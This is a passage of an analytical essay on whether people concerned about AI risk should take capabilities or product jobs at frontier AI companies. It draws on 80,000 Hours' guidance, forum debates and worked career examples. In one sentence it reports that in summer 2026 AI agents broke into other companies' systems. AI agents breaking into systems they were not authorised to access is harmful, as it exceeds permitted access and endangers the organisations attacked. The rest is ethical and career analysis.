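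Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an act, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. They discuss the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. Some agencies left to avoid supporting the killers, while others stayed because refugees would otherwise have died.

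Both theories also apply only if there is wrongdoing to be complicit in. Nobody is complicit if building frontier AI with today's safeguards is a reasonable risk. If it is reckless, a good motive reduces a pretraining engineer's share of the blame but doesn't remove it.

### The tests that 80,000 Hours proposes

The most practical guidance comes from 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. It says people should by default avoid work that directly does serious harm, even if the overall benefits seem greater. The work may violate someone's rights, and it may do hidden damage to the worker's reputation and motivation. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, since an option that looks exceptionally good often looks that way partly because of error. They should be most suspicious when they stand to gain money or status.

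Moral uncertainty is another reason against doing harmful work for a greater good. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so it would be overconfident to act as if only results mattered. There is also often a similar job that does almost as much good without the harm.

The article allows exceptions. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he kept them inefficient and used the profits to save 1,200 of his Jewish workers. 80,000 Hours estimates from its reading of the philosophical literature that many people would accept a harmful act if the benefits were about 100 times the harm. Someone close to consequentialism might accept 10 times, and someone who believes in strict moral rules might require more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough.

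The earlier formulas for career capital give a rough estimate of the benefit of a fallback job. Someone with ten useful years left might spend two of them in a capabilities role, then have a 60% chance of moving to safety work, where the experience would make them 1.5 times as effective. On average, they would contribute the equivalent of 7.2 years of safety work. If they declined the role, they would have a 40% chance of a safety job after a year of searching, which is worth 3.6 years on average. Accepting therefore adds 3.6 years of safety work, at the expense of two years of capabilities work.

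By the earlier estimate, other people lose a quarter of a year of safety work for each year the person spends in the job. If the person leaves after two years whether or not a safety team takes them, the harm is half a year and the benefit is about seven times as large. If they stay in the capabilities role whenever the move falls through, the ratio drops to about three. Even in the first case, the job would have to make them 11 times as effective for the ratio to reach 100. The harm would be larger, and the ratios lower, if some of the safety work has to happen in sequence.

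For ratios between 1 and 100, 80,000 Hours asks four more questions:

- **Is the harm a means to the benefit?** Mostly not. The engineer would learn just as much if the company's progress somehow put nobody in danger. Someone who takes the job to help a careful company stay ahead does intend the speed, though not the loss of time for safety work.
- **Do the people who bear the harm consent?** No. Investors who trade against a hedge fund know they may lose. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, and most of the people at risk have no say at all.
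- **Does one group exploit another?** Probably not in the usual sense, since the companies don't depend on the labour or poverty of most of the people they endanger.
- **Is the arrangement unjust?** Arguably. Staff and shareholders collect large gains now, while everyone shares the risk. Other people also benefit from better software and medicine, but they can't refuse the exchange.

According to 80,000 Hours, a single bad answer means it is probably best to decline the job, though the situation still matters. 80,000 Hours accepts that every career does some harm and applies this default only to serious harm. Without that limit, the default would rule out nearly every capabilities job that does any harm, as well as driving to work, which puts pedestrians at a small risk without their consent.

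So the verdict depends on whether we judge the seriousness of the harm by the employee's own share or by what the whole company does. The article does both. It estimates the harm done by an average finance worker in its main example, but its list of jobs that probably do too much harm includes weapons development and factory farming, where one worker's share may also be small. An applicant who looks only at their own share can defend a capabilities job if the harm is a side effect and the ratio is three to seven. That margin is thin, given that the calculation relies on guesses and the applicant making it would earn a very good salary.

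Most product jobs offer no greater good to weigh against the harm. If a designer has a 30% chance of moving to safety work after two years, and the job makes them no better at it, they can expect to contribute 2.4 years' worth of safety work. That is less than the 3.6 years' worth they could expect to contribute by declining the job.

In its guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would certainly do it. But it thinks it would be too dogmatic to completely rule out a slightly harmful job that builds skills for later.

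### What refusing can achieve

Refusing may also do good by influencing other people. Another specialist in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks it would be good for the field's culture if all conscientious people refused to work on capabilities until there was a better plan for alignment. Each conscientious person who accepts such work weakens that effect.

Glover makes a similar point about the weapons scientist. If the scientist takes the job, the unsuccessful candidates will complain about the shortage of scientific posts and do nothing to discredit weapons research. If he turns it down on principle, he makes such work a little less respectable, and he can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. The effect can also reinforce itself, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more likely to succeed, which brings it more votes at the next election.

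In the mid-1980s, several thousand American researchers, including more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments, jointly pledged not to take money for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Few of them were famous, but the pledge drew attention because so many experts signed it. The programme continued with other researchers.

An unknown applicant who quietly declines an offer has almost no influence on what others do. Glover concedes that a refusal by Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal, but that most people's refusals would hardly matter at all. Williams, who sides with George, agrees that George is not prominent enough to set a precedent and that other chemists have probably already made up their minds. 80,000 Hours likewise expects the signal to be strongest when someone does something unusual and has a large audience.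 The company can't tell from a polite rejection whether the applicant was worried about extinction or preferred a job elsewhere.

Suppose the applicant turns down the job and explains why to friends. If two of them later receive similar offers, and the explanation makes each 5 percentage points less likely to accept, it prevents a tenth of an acceptance on average. That adds about a tenth to the effect of the applicant's own refusal. If a well-known researcher's explanation reached 200 people with offers and persuaded them equally well, it would prevent ten acceptances on average.

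An unknown applicant can still give a refusal more influence by telling the company the reason. Dario Amodei's account of recruits who do this suggests that a few such messages can get a company's attention, though the recruits he described had chosen a competitor. Giving the reason publicly would reach more people but could make it harder to join a safety team at the same company later.

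## How career advisors changed their guidance

80,000 Hours has advised people about jobs in AI for about ten years. Since 2023 it has become more worried about the frontier companies and now warns readers away from most of their jobs, although its overall verdict hasn't changed. Other advisors give firmer answers, both for and against taking non-safety jobs at these companies.

### Early advice and the first complaints

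80,000 Hours grew out of a talk that Benjamin Todd and other Oxford students gave in 2010. It tells people to look for problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that AI became a higher priority around 2016, when OpenAI was new and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wrote a short call for people to work on AI, and told 80,000 Hours in an interview that those who followed it are now often senior in non-profits, safety teams and governments. This is weak evidence for someone joining today, because Todd was describing the successes, and people who entered the field in 2016 had far less competition.

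By June 2023, 80,000 Hours was suggesting jobs at the leading AI companies in many of its career reviews, including those on technical safety research, policy, information security and software engineering. It also had a separate review of non-technical roles at these companies.

Its job board drew complaints early on. One critic objected that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the risks those companies had taken. The board described its vacancies as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, so a reader could easily assume that any job on it would reduce the danger from AI.

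Another critic pointed out that the board mixed jobs that do good directly with jobs that mainly build career capital, and didn't mark which were which. In this critic's Twitter poll, 55% of about 140 voters said they hadn't known this and thought it was important, though a poll of whoever happened to see it is weak evidence about the board's users in general. The confusion matters for someone considering a fallback, because a person who takes a job to learn should be planning when to leave, and has no reason to if they think the job itself is helping.

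Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that nearly every job offers both direct impact and career capital, and that they couldn't score the two separately. They rewrote the job board's explanations and planned to highlight the organisations they thought most promising. The critic considered the problem mostly solved in September 2023, but after another look in August 2026 again called the board misleading.

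### Eleven answers from 22 specialists

Before publishing its first full review of jobs at these companies, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities or avoid them. It chose people whom it considered especially well informed and knew to disagree with one another. Eleven replied. It published their answers anonymously and in full, with minor edits, and said the answers probably represented the range of views in the larger group reasonably well.

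The answers don't use a common scale, so any count involves judgement. Roughly four of the eleven respondents are open to taking a capabilities job, usually with conditions such as staying ready to leave. Another four are opposed or sceptical by default, and the remaining three think it depends mostly on the project or the person.

Specialists disagree about these jobs partly because they have different people in mind, so both sides could be right. One who favours such jobs is thinking of an ordinary engineer, whose effect on progress is usually small. One who opposes them is thinking of top researchers, and argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by slowing capabilities work and speeding up safety work.

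The specialists also disagree about what a capabilities employee might achieve. One thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build very powerful AI can trust each other enough to agree on rules and enforce them. On this view, a capabilities job is worthwhile if the employee, without deceiving anyone, reduces by about 1% one major company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. The same specialist thinks people who can't judge their effect on these relationships should stay out of capabilities research. No new engineer could measure such an effect, and few would have any contact with a rival company, so in practice this test rules out most fallback jobs.

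Several specialists care about secrecy, though they disagree on other points. One opponent of capabilities work would tolerate it inside a careful team that never publishes. Another advises people to ask an employer to state clearly that its research will always stay private. A third, who thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is harmful, still asks how the team will use and disclose the results. This advice has less force now that frontier companies keep much of their capabilities research secret. Secrecy hasn't stopped them from racing, and rivals can still learn from a released product.

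The survey is useful as a collection of arguments, but it can't show what most experts think. 80,000 Hours deliberately picked people with different views, so an even split among them partly reflects who it picked. Half of them, 11 people, didn't answer. If all 11 had favoured capabilities jobs, the share in favour would have been 68%, and if none had, it would have been 18%. Readers also can't tell which of the anonymous specialists worked at an AI company or owned shares in one.

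The question was also broader than the one a rejected applicant faces, covering alignment research that happens to improve models, academic projects and senior posts. One answer defends research on amplification, in which people use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and doesn't cover taking a job to build skills. Another is a single sentence long. The answers are also old, and one appears to describe GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model.

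80,000 Hours ran two follow-up surveys, but it doesn't appear to have published the answers.

### The review of June 2023

80,000 Hours published its review in June 2023 and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, with the words "non-safety roles" in the title. Its verdict was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thought a job at a leading AI company would be the best way for some readers to do good, but that other jobs there might be very harmful.

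In its review, 80,000 Hours was fairly encouraging to beginners. It called the career capital "often excellent" and thought this mattered more early in a career than the work's direct effects, because a beginner would probably have little impact "whether for good or for bad". It considered advancing capabilities probably harmful overall, but expected many such roles, especially junior ones, to do no harm.

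The review also told readers not to take certain positions unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. These included work that makes training very large models more efficient, which a junior engineer on a pretraining team might do. 80,000 Hours guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs were somewhat likely to be harmful too.

80,000 Hours said it didn't know how capabilities jobs fit into its framework for harmful work. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could do harm by advancing capabilities, but said it "could easily change" its mind.

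80,000 Hours wouldn't say which company was best, but thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". A forum reader asked for a firmer opinion, arguing that the choice of company mattered even more if advancing capabilities was probably harmful, as 80,000 Hours itself believed. 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view beyond thinking that those three took existential risk more seriously than other companies.

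This text changed little for almost a year. In May 2024, six months after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still described all three companies as reasonably inclined towards safety. The main difference was that "lab" had mostly become "company".

### What changed in August 2024

When it posted the revised review on the forum, 80,000 Hours said it had decided in May 2024 to make the update because events of the previous year had made it "more concerned" about working for frontier companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take jobs there.

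| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "it's complicated" | "it's complicated" |
| Possible harm from some roles | "very harmful for some people" | "extremely harmful" |
| Jobs to avoid unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company | "certain positions" | the "vast majority of jobs" |
| Junior capabilities roles | Many "will not be harmful" | No such reassurance |
| Companies' attitude to the risks | "increasingly concerned" | "at least somewhat concerned" |
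| Shaping the company from inside | One of three main advantages | Probably not "a big reason" to join |

In 2024, 80,000 Hours kept its verdict and the "awesome" test but applied the test to far more jobs. In 2023, the test had covered some technical work and, less firmly, marketing and fundraising. It now covered all research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as business, product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations. Designers and recruiters, who had previously received almost no advice, were now advised to stay away, while the advice for pretraining engineers changed much less.

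80,000 Hours also became more suspicious of the career capital argument. It still ranked the companies among the best places to prepare for a career in AI safety, but it moved to a footnote the case for doing slightly harmful work to build skills. There it said it was wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions. It also added financial and social pressure to the list of main disadvantages, dropped the difficulty of getting hired from that list, and added high pay and prestige to the advantages.

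It was also more specific about companies. It described the 2023 fight over control of OpenAI and the resignations of safety researchers the following spring, and said these events cast doubt on how reliably OpenAI would put safety first. It also mentioned OpenAI's former ban on criticism by departing staff. It didn't say which event had led to which change, so it's unclear whether the "awesome" test would have been widened without the events at OpenAI.

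The guidance may also have changed because the alternatives had improved, and a job with the same risks is harder to justify when there are more good substitutes for it. In 2023, the section on where to work began "We're really not sure" and mentioned large technology companies and start-ups. The 2024 version listed government institutes, think tanks, non-profits, university groups and AI companies that don't push the frontier, and 80,000 Hours wrote that the field had grown a lot in a few years.

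A smaller change was to the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Both versions link to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours disclosed in a note that Karnofsky had co-founded its largest funder. In the revised version, it added that he is married to Anthropic's president.

Since August 2024, 80,000 Hours has made only small edits to its review, such as adding a paragraph on OpenAI's legal restructuring and some newer links. Its list of leading companies still begins "As of summer 2024", and the advice doesn't account for the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems and two companies paused some training. 80,000 Hours warned in the review that it might become outdated quickly.

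### The dispute over OpenAI's job listings

In July 2024, while 80,000 Hours was still revising its review, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum urged it to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, but according to the critic it had delivered far less before closing the team. OpenAI had also stopped former staff from criticising it, so outsiders couldn't assume that those who stayed silent had no concerns. Several former employees had said, publicly or privately, that its safety culture wasn't ready for AGI.

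The critic accepted that some individuals might do good at OpenAI but objected to advertising the jobs to strangers, because useful safety work there would require unusual skill and a clear understanding of the company, and a job board can't select for either. Since OpenAI had broken promises before, the critic wanted it to take difficult steps, such as replacing its chief executive, before its jobs were advertised again.

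Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety and had already cut the company's listings about a month earlier. The board now included only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, a small share of those the company advertised. Barnes defended listing the security jobs even if OpenAI was reckless, because a stolen model could do harm whoever had built it. So from the summer of 2024, 80,000 Hours no longer directed people to product or capabilities jobs at OpenAI.

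Recognising a direct safety job was harder. The critic picked an OpenAI vacancy in alignment science and guessed, with 60% confidence, that it was mainly a capabilities role labelled as safety work. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to something less concerned with safety.

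Neither test gives an applicant much protection. A year is half of a two-year plan, and a company can close a team without first changing its goal. Barnes considered OpenAI's preparedness team a good place to work. The company reportedly shut it down two years later, though OpenAI disputes that description.

Other forum members argued that listing a job looks like endorsing the company, even with disclaimers. One asked who would benefit, since anyone able to do good safety work at OpenAI would already know that it was hiring. A listing would most affect undecided people, who might accept a job because 80,000 Hours seemed to approve. This objection is strongest for famous companies, but it is weaker for security engineers outside the AI safety field, who may know OpenAI well but not have considered that guarding its models could reduce catastrophic risk.

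One forum member suggested splitting the job board into a list of employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to support and a longer list of jobs that might do good. Another liked this idea but also wanted blunt warnings about particular employers, even if a company took offence. Barnes kept a single list and rewrote the notice that appears with OpenAI's vacancies.

In a separate comment, Barnes said 80,000 Hours wouldn't list a job it considered harmful in the hope that its readers would do less harm than whoever else might take it. Barnes called this "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also wouldn't list a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly. But it might list one in which the average recruit would do harm and a typical user of its job board would do good.

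### How the board works now

Under the policy in force in June 2026, 80,000 Hours says that listing a job means it endorses "the role, not the organisation". It lists jobs that help solve a major problem, build career capital, or both. It would almost never recommend a job that directly does serious harm, even if the person hopes to achieve something better by taking it. But it says a role that doesn't directly do serious harm can be worth taking at an organisation that does harm overall, if the role is significantly better than the person's other options.

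The policy refers readers to the review of frontier companies on how much harm a junior capabilities role does directly. It has no special rule for OpenAI, so an applicant can't tell from it whether the 2024 restrictions still apply.

For employers and types of job it knows well, 80,000 Hours normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy. That is long enough to check the title and the team, but not to find out whether an alignment job is mostly product work, the question that Barnes and the critic couldn't settle in a long exchange.

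80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing on its job board as a positive sign and the absence of one as neutral, because it can't review every vacancy. For a non-safety job at a frontier AI company, treating absence as neutral is misleading on its own. 80,000 Hours may not have looked at the job, or may have looked and rejected it, and it advises against most such jobs in its review.

### The advice in 2026

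Todd rewrote his career guide, also called *80,000 Hours*, for a new edition published in May 2026. Its publisher, Penguin (2026), describes it as a guide to finding a fulfilling and impactful career "in an age of AI". In his interviews that month, Todd largely kept the existing advice on frontier companies.

He told The Cognitive Revolution that his short answer was still "it's complicated". He wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more safety-conscious company to help it win, but he pointed out how convenient it is to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He wants people who reach that conclusion to question their motives and to have a concrete strategy, including a reason it has to happen inside the company. "I'll learn a lot and see what comes up" would not be enough, but a plan to learn how to run large evaluations and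 then apply to METR might be.

Todd also spoke to people who hadn't been hired for safety work, which is true of most people considering a fallback. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that they spend the next one or two years learning a skill that AI safety needs. They could do this in almost any field, and his examples were a start-up, government and work on a different cause. He didn't mention frontier companies, which shows that he sees plenty of other places to learn but isn't a warning against them.

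His third suggestion was to help without changing jobs, for example by donating. METR had told him that it had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. A reader of the 2024 review had already proposed that people at frontier companies donate at least the difference between their pay and what they would earn in a safety job elsewhere. That would fund safety work and test whether they had taken the job for the money. By Ryan Kidd's salary estimates, a junior engineer who donated the difference to FAR AI would fund another research scientist there, before tax and overheads.

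In late November, *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) also addressed people who can't move to full-time work on the problem. Wiblin wants them to pressure politicians, and thinks the general public could together have a larger effect than the AI companies. He estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence. If so, an engineer who turns down a pretraining job and campaigns in the evenings denies the company a rarer skill than a salesperson who does the same.

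Some newer advice is for people who already work at the companies or are sure they will. 80,000 Hours has added links to Neel Nanda's interview, Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, and a post called *Ten people on the inside*. *Ten people on the inside* presents Redwood Research's idea that even a handful of employees who care about catastrophic risk could do a lot of good at a company that otherwise neglects it, because the first few safety measures are the easiest and most useful. Insiders could also raise the alarm in an emergency.

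Todd finds this argument plausible but thinks few people could act on it, because most who disagree with their company's mission soon leave and people tend to become more like their colleagues. He would still like some worried people at every leading company, because he finds the alternative frightening. The argument is mainly about employees who can spend their time on safety measures, so it gives little support for taking a product or pretraining job that leaves no time for such work.

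Carlsmith's post explains why he joined a frontier company to help shape how a model behaves. He states that he speaks only for himself, but he showed the post to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it. That is a reason to give it somewhat less weight, though many people who join frontier companies publish nothing about their reasons.

The main careers page is 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, last updated in September 2026. It directs readers first to policy, technical safety research, building up the safety field, and security.

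### What other advisors recommend

Karnofsky, whose article both versions of the review link to, has since joined Anthropic. In a late 2025 interview that Wiblin summarised, Karnofsky said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but put the odds of a good outcome at about even. He thinks Anthropic is managing to compete while prioritising safety. A frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that others adopt, make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, and tell the world what the strongest models can do.

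All three depend on Anthropic staying competitive, so they indirectly support capabilities and product jobs there, but they support safety jobs much more directly. Karnofsky has a personal stake in the company, which is a reason to check his claims against others. However, before he worked for an AI company, he had made similar arguments about what careful ones could do.

Zvi Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, arguing against working at AI companies except in some safety roles. His argument is included in the 80,000 Hours collection *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. Rob Wiblin replied on the podcast that 80,000 Hours considered the question complicated. Its revised review has since moved closer to Mowshowitz's position by discouraging most non-safety jobs by default. Unlike Mowshowitz, 80,000 Hours makes an exception for readers who trust the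 company.

A writer gave a stricter answer in 2025, after several promising software engineers had asked whether they should work at a frontier company. The writer always tells them no, and also advises against most safety jobs because a company can use safety research to improve its products or to justify building larger models. The writer credits the companies with some important research but thinks none of them is on course to solve the hardest problems.

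On career capital, the writer argues that anyone who can get hired for machine-learning research at a frontier company is already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere. The writer also considers the companies poor places to learn, because teams are chaotic, people leave often, and few employees have time to teach. The writer recommends working in policy or at groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

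This is good advice for someone who has such an alternative, but less helpful to someone those groups have already rejected. An engineer may be good enough to do valuable research and still find nobody to fund it, in which case the realistic alternative is an ordinary technology job or another fellowship.

Campaigners for a pause mostly object to the work itself. Holly Elmore has told people since at least 2025 not to work for the companies. A forum member in one of the job board debates wanted the effective altruism movement to denounce the whole industry and discourage talented young people from joining it. Someone else replied that the movement's aim was to build AI safely, and that stopping would give up large benefits in areas such as health. For people who want to make the industry less respectable, anyone who joins for a good reason is a setback, even if they sincerely plan to move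 to safety work.

Other career services start from different assumptions. Probably Good, a non-profit that also advises on careers with a social impact, runs its own job board. Barnes recommends the 80,000 Hours board to people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years, because 80,000 Hours selects jobs and training opportunities with that in mind. Barnes sees Probably Good as the better match for people without a firm view on timing. Someone who uses only the 80,000 Hours board therefore sees only openings chosen with that forecast in mind, and a person who doubts the forecast may find good ways to build skills that the board leaves out.

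### Disagreements about facts and about values

Todd thinks most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who consider catastrophe very likely and see little hope for alignment research want an indefinite pause, which a job at a frontier company does nothing to bring about. People who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, and that nobody can stop AI development, are more eager to work inside these companies and improve the odds.

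This can't be the whole explanation. Karnofsky gives only even odds of a good outcome, so he is more pessimistic than many critics of the industry, yet he still works at Anthropic. He and the writer who always says no seem to disagree about whether people inside a company can reduce the danger by more than they add to it. That is a factual question, and the evidence on junior staff mostly favours the writer.

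They also disagree about what the companies want. Karnofsky rejects the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, one company or employee holding back achieves little, because the others want to go fast anyway. His position was easier to defend in 2025 than in 2026, when leaders of the three main companies said they could support slowing down if their rivals did too, which is close to what a prisoner's dilemma would predict. The leaders may not have meant it, and only a real agreement would show whether they did.

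The dispute over career capital is also factual, and easier to settle. 80,000 Hours ranks the companies among the best places to learn and the writer thinks they teach beginners badly, but neither offers data. Researchers could help resolve it by interviewing junior staff about how much supervision they get, and by comparing their later work with that of people who spent the same two years in ordinary technology jobs.

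Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. One is whether a person may take part in harmful work for the sake of what they will do later. Another is how to treat a company that has broken its promises. The critic of the OpenAI listings wanted 80,000 Hours to withdraw its help until OpenAI proved it had changed, whereas Barnes judged each job by the good it might do. A third is whether everyone worried about AI should refuse to work at these companies. Todd is unsure which approach will matter, so he would rather see some people campaign for a pause while others work inside the companies, but people who think taking part is wrong can't accept that division of labour.

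An advisor's task also differs from that of the person with the offer, because the advice reaches many people. Suppose ten readers take capabilities jobs because a career guide encourages them. One moves to safety work as planned and does 10 units of good overall. The other nine never move, and each does 2 units of harm. The guide has then done 8 units of net harm, even though it was right for one reader. A careful advisor who couldn't tell in advance which readers would move would discourage all ten.

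This may be why Barnes hesitates to recommend to a stranger what might be right for a particular person. It also means that someone can reasonably depart from the general advice, but only with evidence the advisor lacked, such as a written agreement on a transfer date or a safety team that has already worked with them. Most people who expect to be the exception will have only their own confidence, as did the nine readers who never moved.

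## The choice worked through for three people

Hannah, Marek and Denise are invented. Each wants to reduce severe risks from AI, and each has one offer from a frontier AI company and one real alternative. Their offers are based on jobs that Anthropic has advertised. Anthropic has the best safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, so an offer that looks bad at Anthropic would probably look worse at a rival.

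Hannah worked as a software engineer for five years, finished a safety fellowship, and was then rejected by every safety team she applied to. She could take the job described in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Web Product*, building the Claude app. Marek, a senior engineer who has run large computing systems, has to choose between the jobs described in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Denise has marketed consumer apps for eight years. Her offer matches Anthropic's *Product Marketing Manager, Consumer*, and her alternative matches the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Communications Senior Associate / Manager* (2026).

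| Person | Offer and base pay | Alternative and base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Product engineer, $320,000–405,000 | Ordinary software job with research in the evenings, about $160,000 (assumed) |
| Marek | Pretraining engineer, $315,000–560,000 | Evaluation engineer at METR, $286,000–503,000 |
| Denise | Consumer marketing manager, $255,000–320,000 | Communications manager at a policy institute, $100,000–110,000 |

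The company's offers also include shares.

All three have ten useful years left and would spend two of them in the company job. They would then move to safety work or, if no safety team wanted them, leave the company. A year of safety work by one person counts as 1. With 1,000 people in the safety field, bringing powerful AI forward by an hour removes 0.11 years of that work. All the chances and multipliers below are guesses, chosen to show how the decision works.

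### Hannah: building the app

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the company's headcount at the end of September. Suppose Hannah adds an average employee's share of revenue, and 1% more revenue speeds up progress by 0.2%. A year of her work then brings AI forward by

1/5,300 × 0.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 20 minutes.

The safety field loses about two weeks of one person's work as a result. The true loss is probably smaller, because customers pay mainly for the model and would keep paying if the app team had one fewer engineer.

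She would learn how a company turns a new model ability into a product millions of people use, and how to work in a large codebase. But the job asks for five years of experience, so she already has much of the engineering skill it would teach, and it offers little practice in research. Her alternative is a job at a firm that builds medical software on existing models. She would work on a paper with her fellowship mentor in the evenings. Any safety team could read the paper, while her work on the app would impress mostly people inside the company. Suppose she would be equally good at safety work after either job.

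Hannah's chance of getting into safety work matters most. About 80% of the former fellows in Christopher Clay's data were still in the field, but her rejections suggest that her chances are lower. Suppose two years of evening research give her a 35% chance of a safety job, and two years at Anthropic give her 30%. At Anthropic she would be near the safety teams, but they rarely need someone who builds web pages. The evening research is then worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 years of safety work. The Anthropic job is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 years, or 2.3 after subtracting the harm from speeding up AI, so she should decline it, though the difference is small.

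The answer reverses if Hannah's chance of a transfer is above 36%. If a safety manager had seen her code and agreed to take her for a day a week, the chance might be 60%, and the offer would be worth 4.7 years. She can find out how likely a transfer is before she replies to the offer. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people seeking advice should write to someone who joined a team in the past six months, because team leaders rarely have time to answer. Hannah should also ask which team she would join, since Anthropic chooses the team for another group of engineering jobs only after the interviews. A team whose software the safety researchers use every day would suit her much better than one that designs menus.

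Her team wants Claude to act on users' behalf and connect to their other tools, and she would have some influence over details such as when it must ask permission before sending an email or deleting a file. A cautious default would protect many people, though it wouldn't affect what the next model can do.

The pay is at least twice what she would otherwise earn, and she would be new. A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suspects that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. A newcomer among thousands of employees is probably influenced more than she influences others. Nanda says even he has to actively work to keep a view very different from that of the people around him. The ordinary job carries a similar risk, because her colleagues at the medical firm might not care about AI catastrophe,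 and evening research is easy to give up after a long day.

The offer is hard to defend morally if the chance of moving is 30%, because it does some harm and no more good than the alternative. If the chance is 60%, the offer adds two years of safety work for a harm of about a month, a ratio of more than 25 to 1. 80,000 Hours thinks a much lower ratio, between 2 and 5 to 1, may be enough when the harm is only a side effect.

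### Marek: pretraining or evaluation

Marek would speed up AI far more than Hannah. The pretraining team runs experiments to make training more efficient, keeps large runs from failing, and adds new network designs. An average researcher brings AI forward by an estimated 2.2 hours a year. If Marek does three times as much, and the company could replace 30% of that by hiring someone else, his work brings AI forward by 2.2 × 3 × 0.7 ≈ 4.6 hours a year. The safety field would then lose 0.53 years of work for every year he stays.

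Anthropic promises him experience with some of the industry's largest training runs, and says the knowledge he builds will grow in ways that "can't be easily transferred". This is meant to attract applicants, but it should worry someone who plans to use the knowledge elsewhere. METR asks for strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and doesn't list experience training models. But it has run evaluations using companies' internal information about training, which a former pretraining engineer would understand better than most. Suppose two years at Anthropic would make him 1.5 times as useful.

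His chance of moving to safety work later is fairly good because METR wants him now. But the pretraining team often works evenings and weekends during launches, which leaves little time for safety projects, and in two years he may no longer want to move. If his chance of moving is 60%, the offer is worth 0.6 × 1.5 × 8 = 7.2 years of safety work, minus 1.1 for speeding up AI development, which leaves 6.1. METR is worth the full ten years because he would start at once. To match that, the pretraining job would have to make him 2.3 times as effective.

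METR also gives him more influence. He would test new models and explain the results to companies and regulators. METR says it can't yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require. An engineer used to large systems could work directly on that problem. On the pretraining team, he might become an adviser executives trust, but only after several years of making the models stronger.

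He would give up less salary than people might expect, since the midpoints of the two ranges are about $438,000 and $395,000. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. The gap is wider for the most senior people, since Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* role pays up to $850,000. His main loss would be the shares. When a reader asked Joe Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares, Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real but that he wouldn't turn down that much money casually. He gave weight to donations, but also to his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work. Marek would feel the same temptation, and more strongly after two years than he does today.

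The order of the jobs matters for the same reason. He could go from METR to Anthropic without much trouble, but if he went the other way, METR would have to worry about his Anthropic shares because it is an independent evaluator.

The usual moral defence of a fallback job is that it leads to safety work the person couldn't otherwise get. Marek can't use this defence because he already has an offer for a safety job.

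Believing that the world is safer if Anthropic leads could reverse the answer. With the invented figures used earlier, and if rivals copy nothing, each year that Anthropic gains lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points through its lead and raises it by 2 through lost time. The net reduction of 3 points equals what the whole safety field achieves in a year and a half. Speeding up Anthropic then does good, so Marek has no reason to leave pretraining if the move to safety falls through. The value of the offer rises to 11.3 years, slightly more than METR's ten, but METR is ahead again if rivals match more than about a fifth of the speedup.

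If Marek couldn't leave Britain, he probably couldn't join METR, which wants its technical staff in Berkeley three to five days a week. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* role would still be open to him, offering £250,000 to £435,000 for similar work. The closest substitute for METR would be the UK government's AI Security Institute. It would probably pay him much less, but 80,000 Hours thinks low pay makes it harder for government institutes to recruit, so one more senior engineer might matter more there.

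### Denise: marketing or policy

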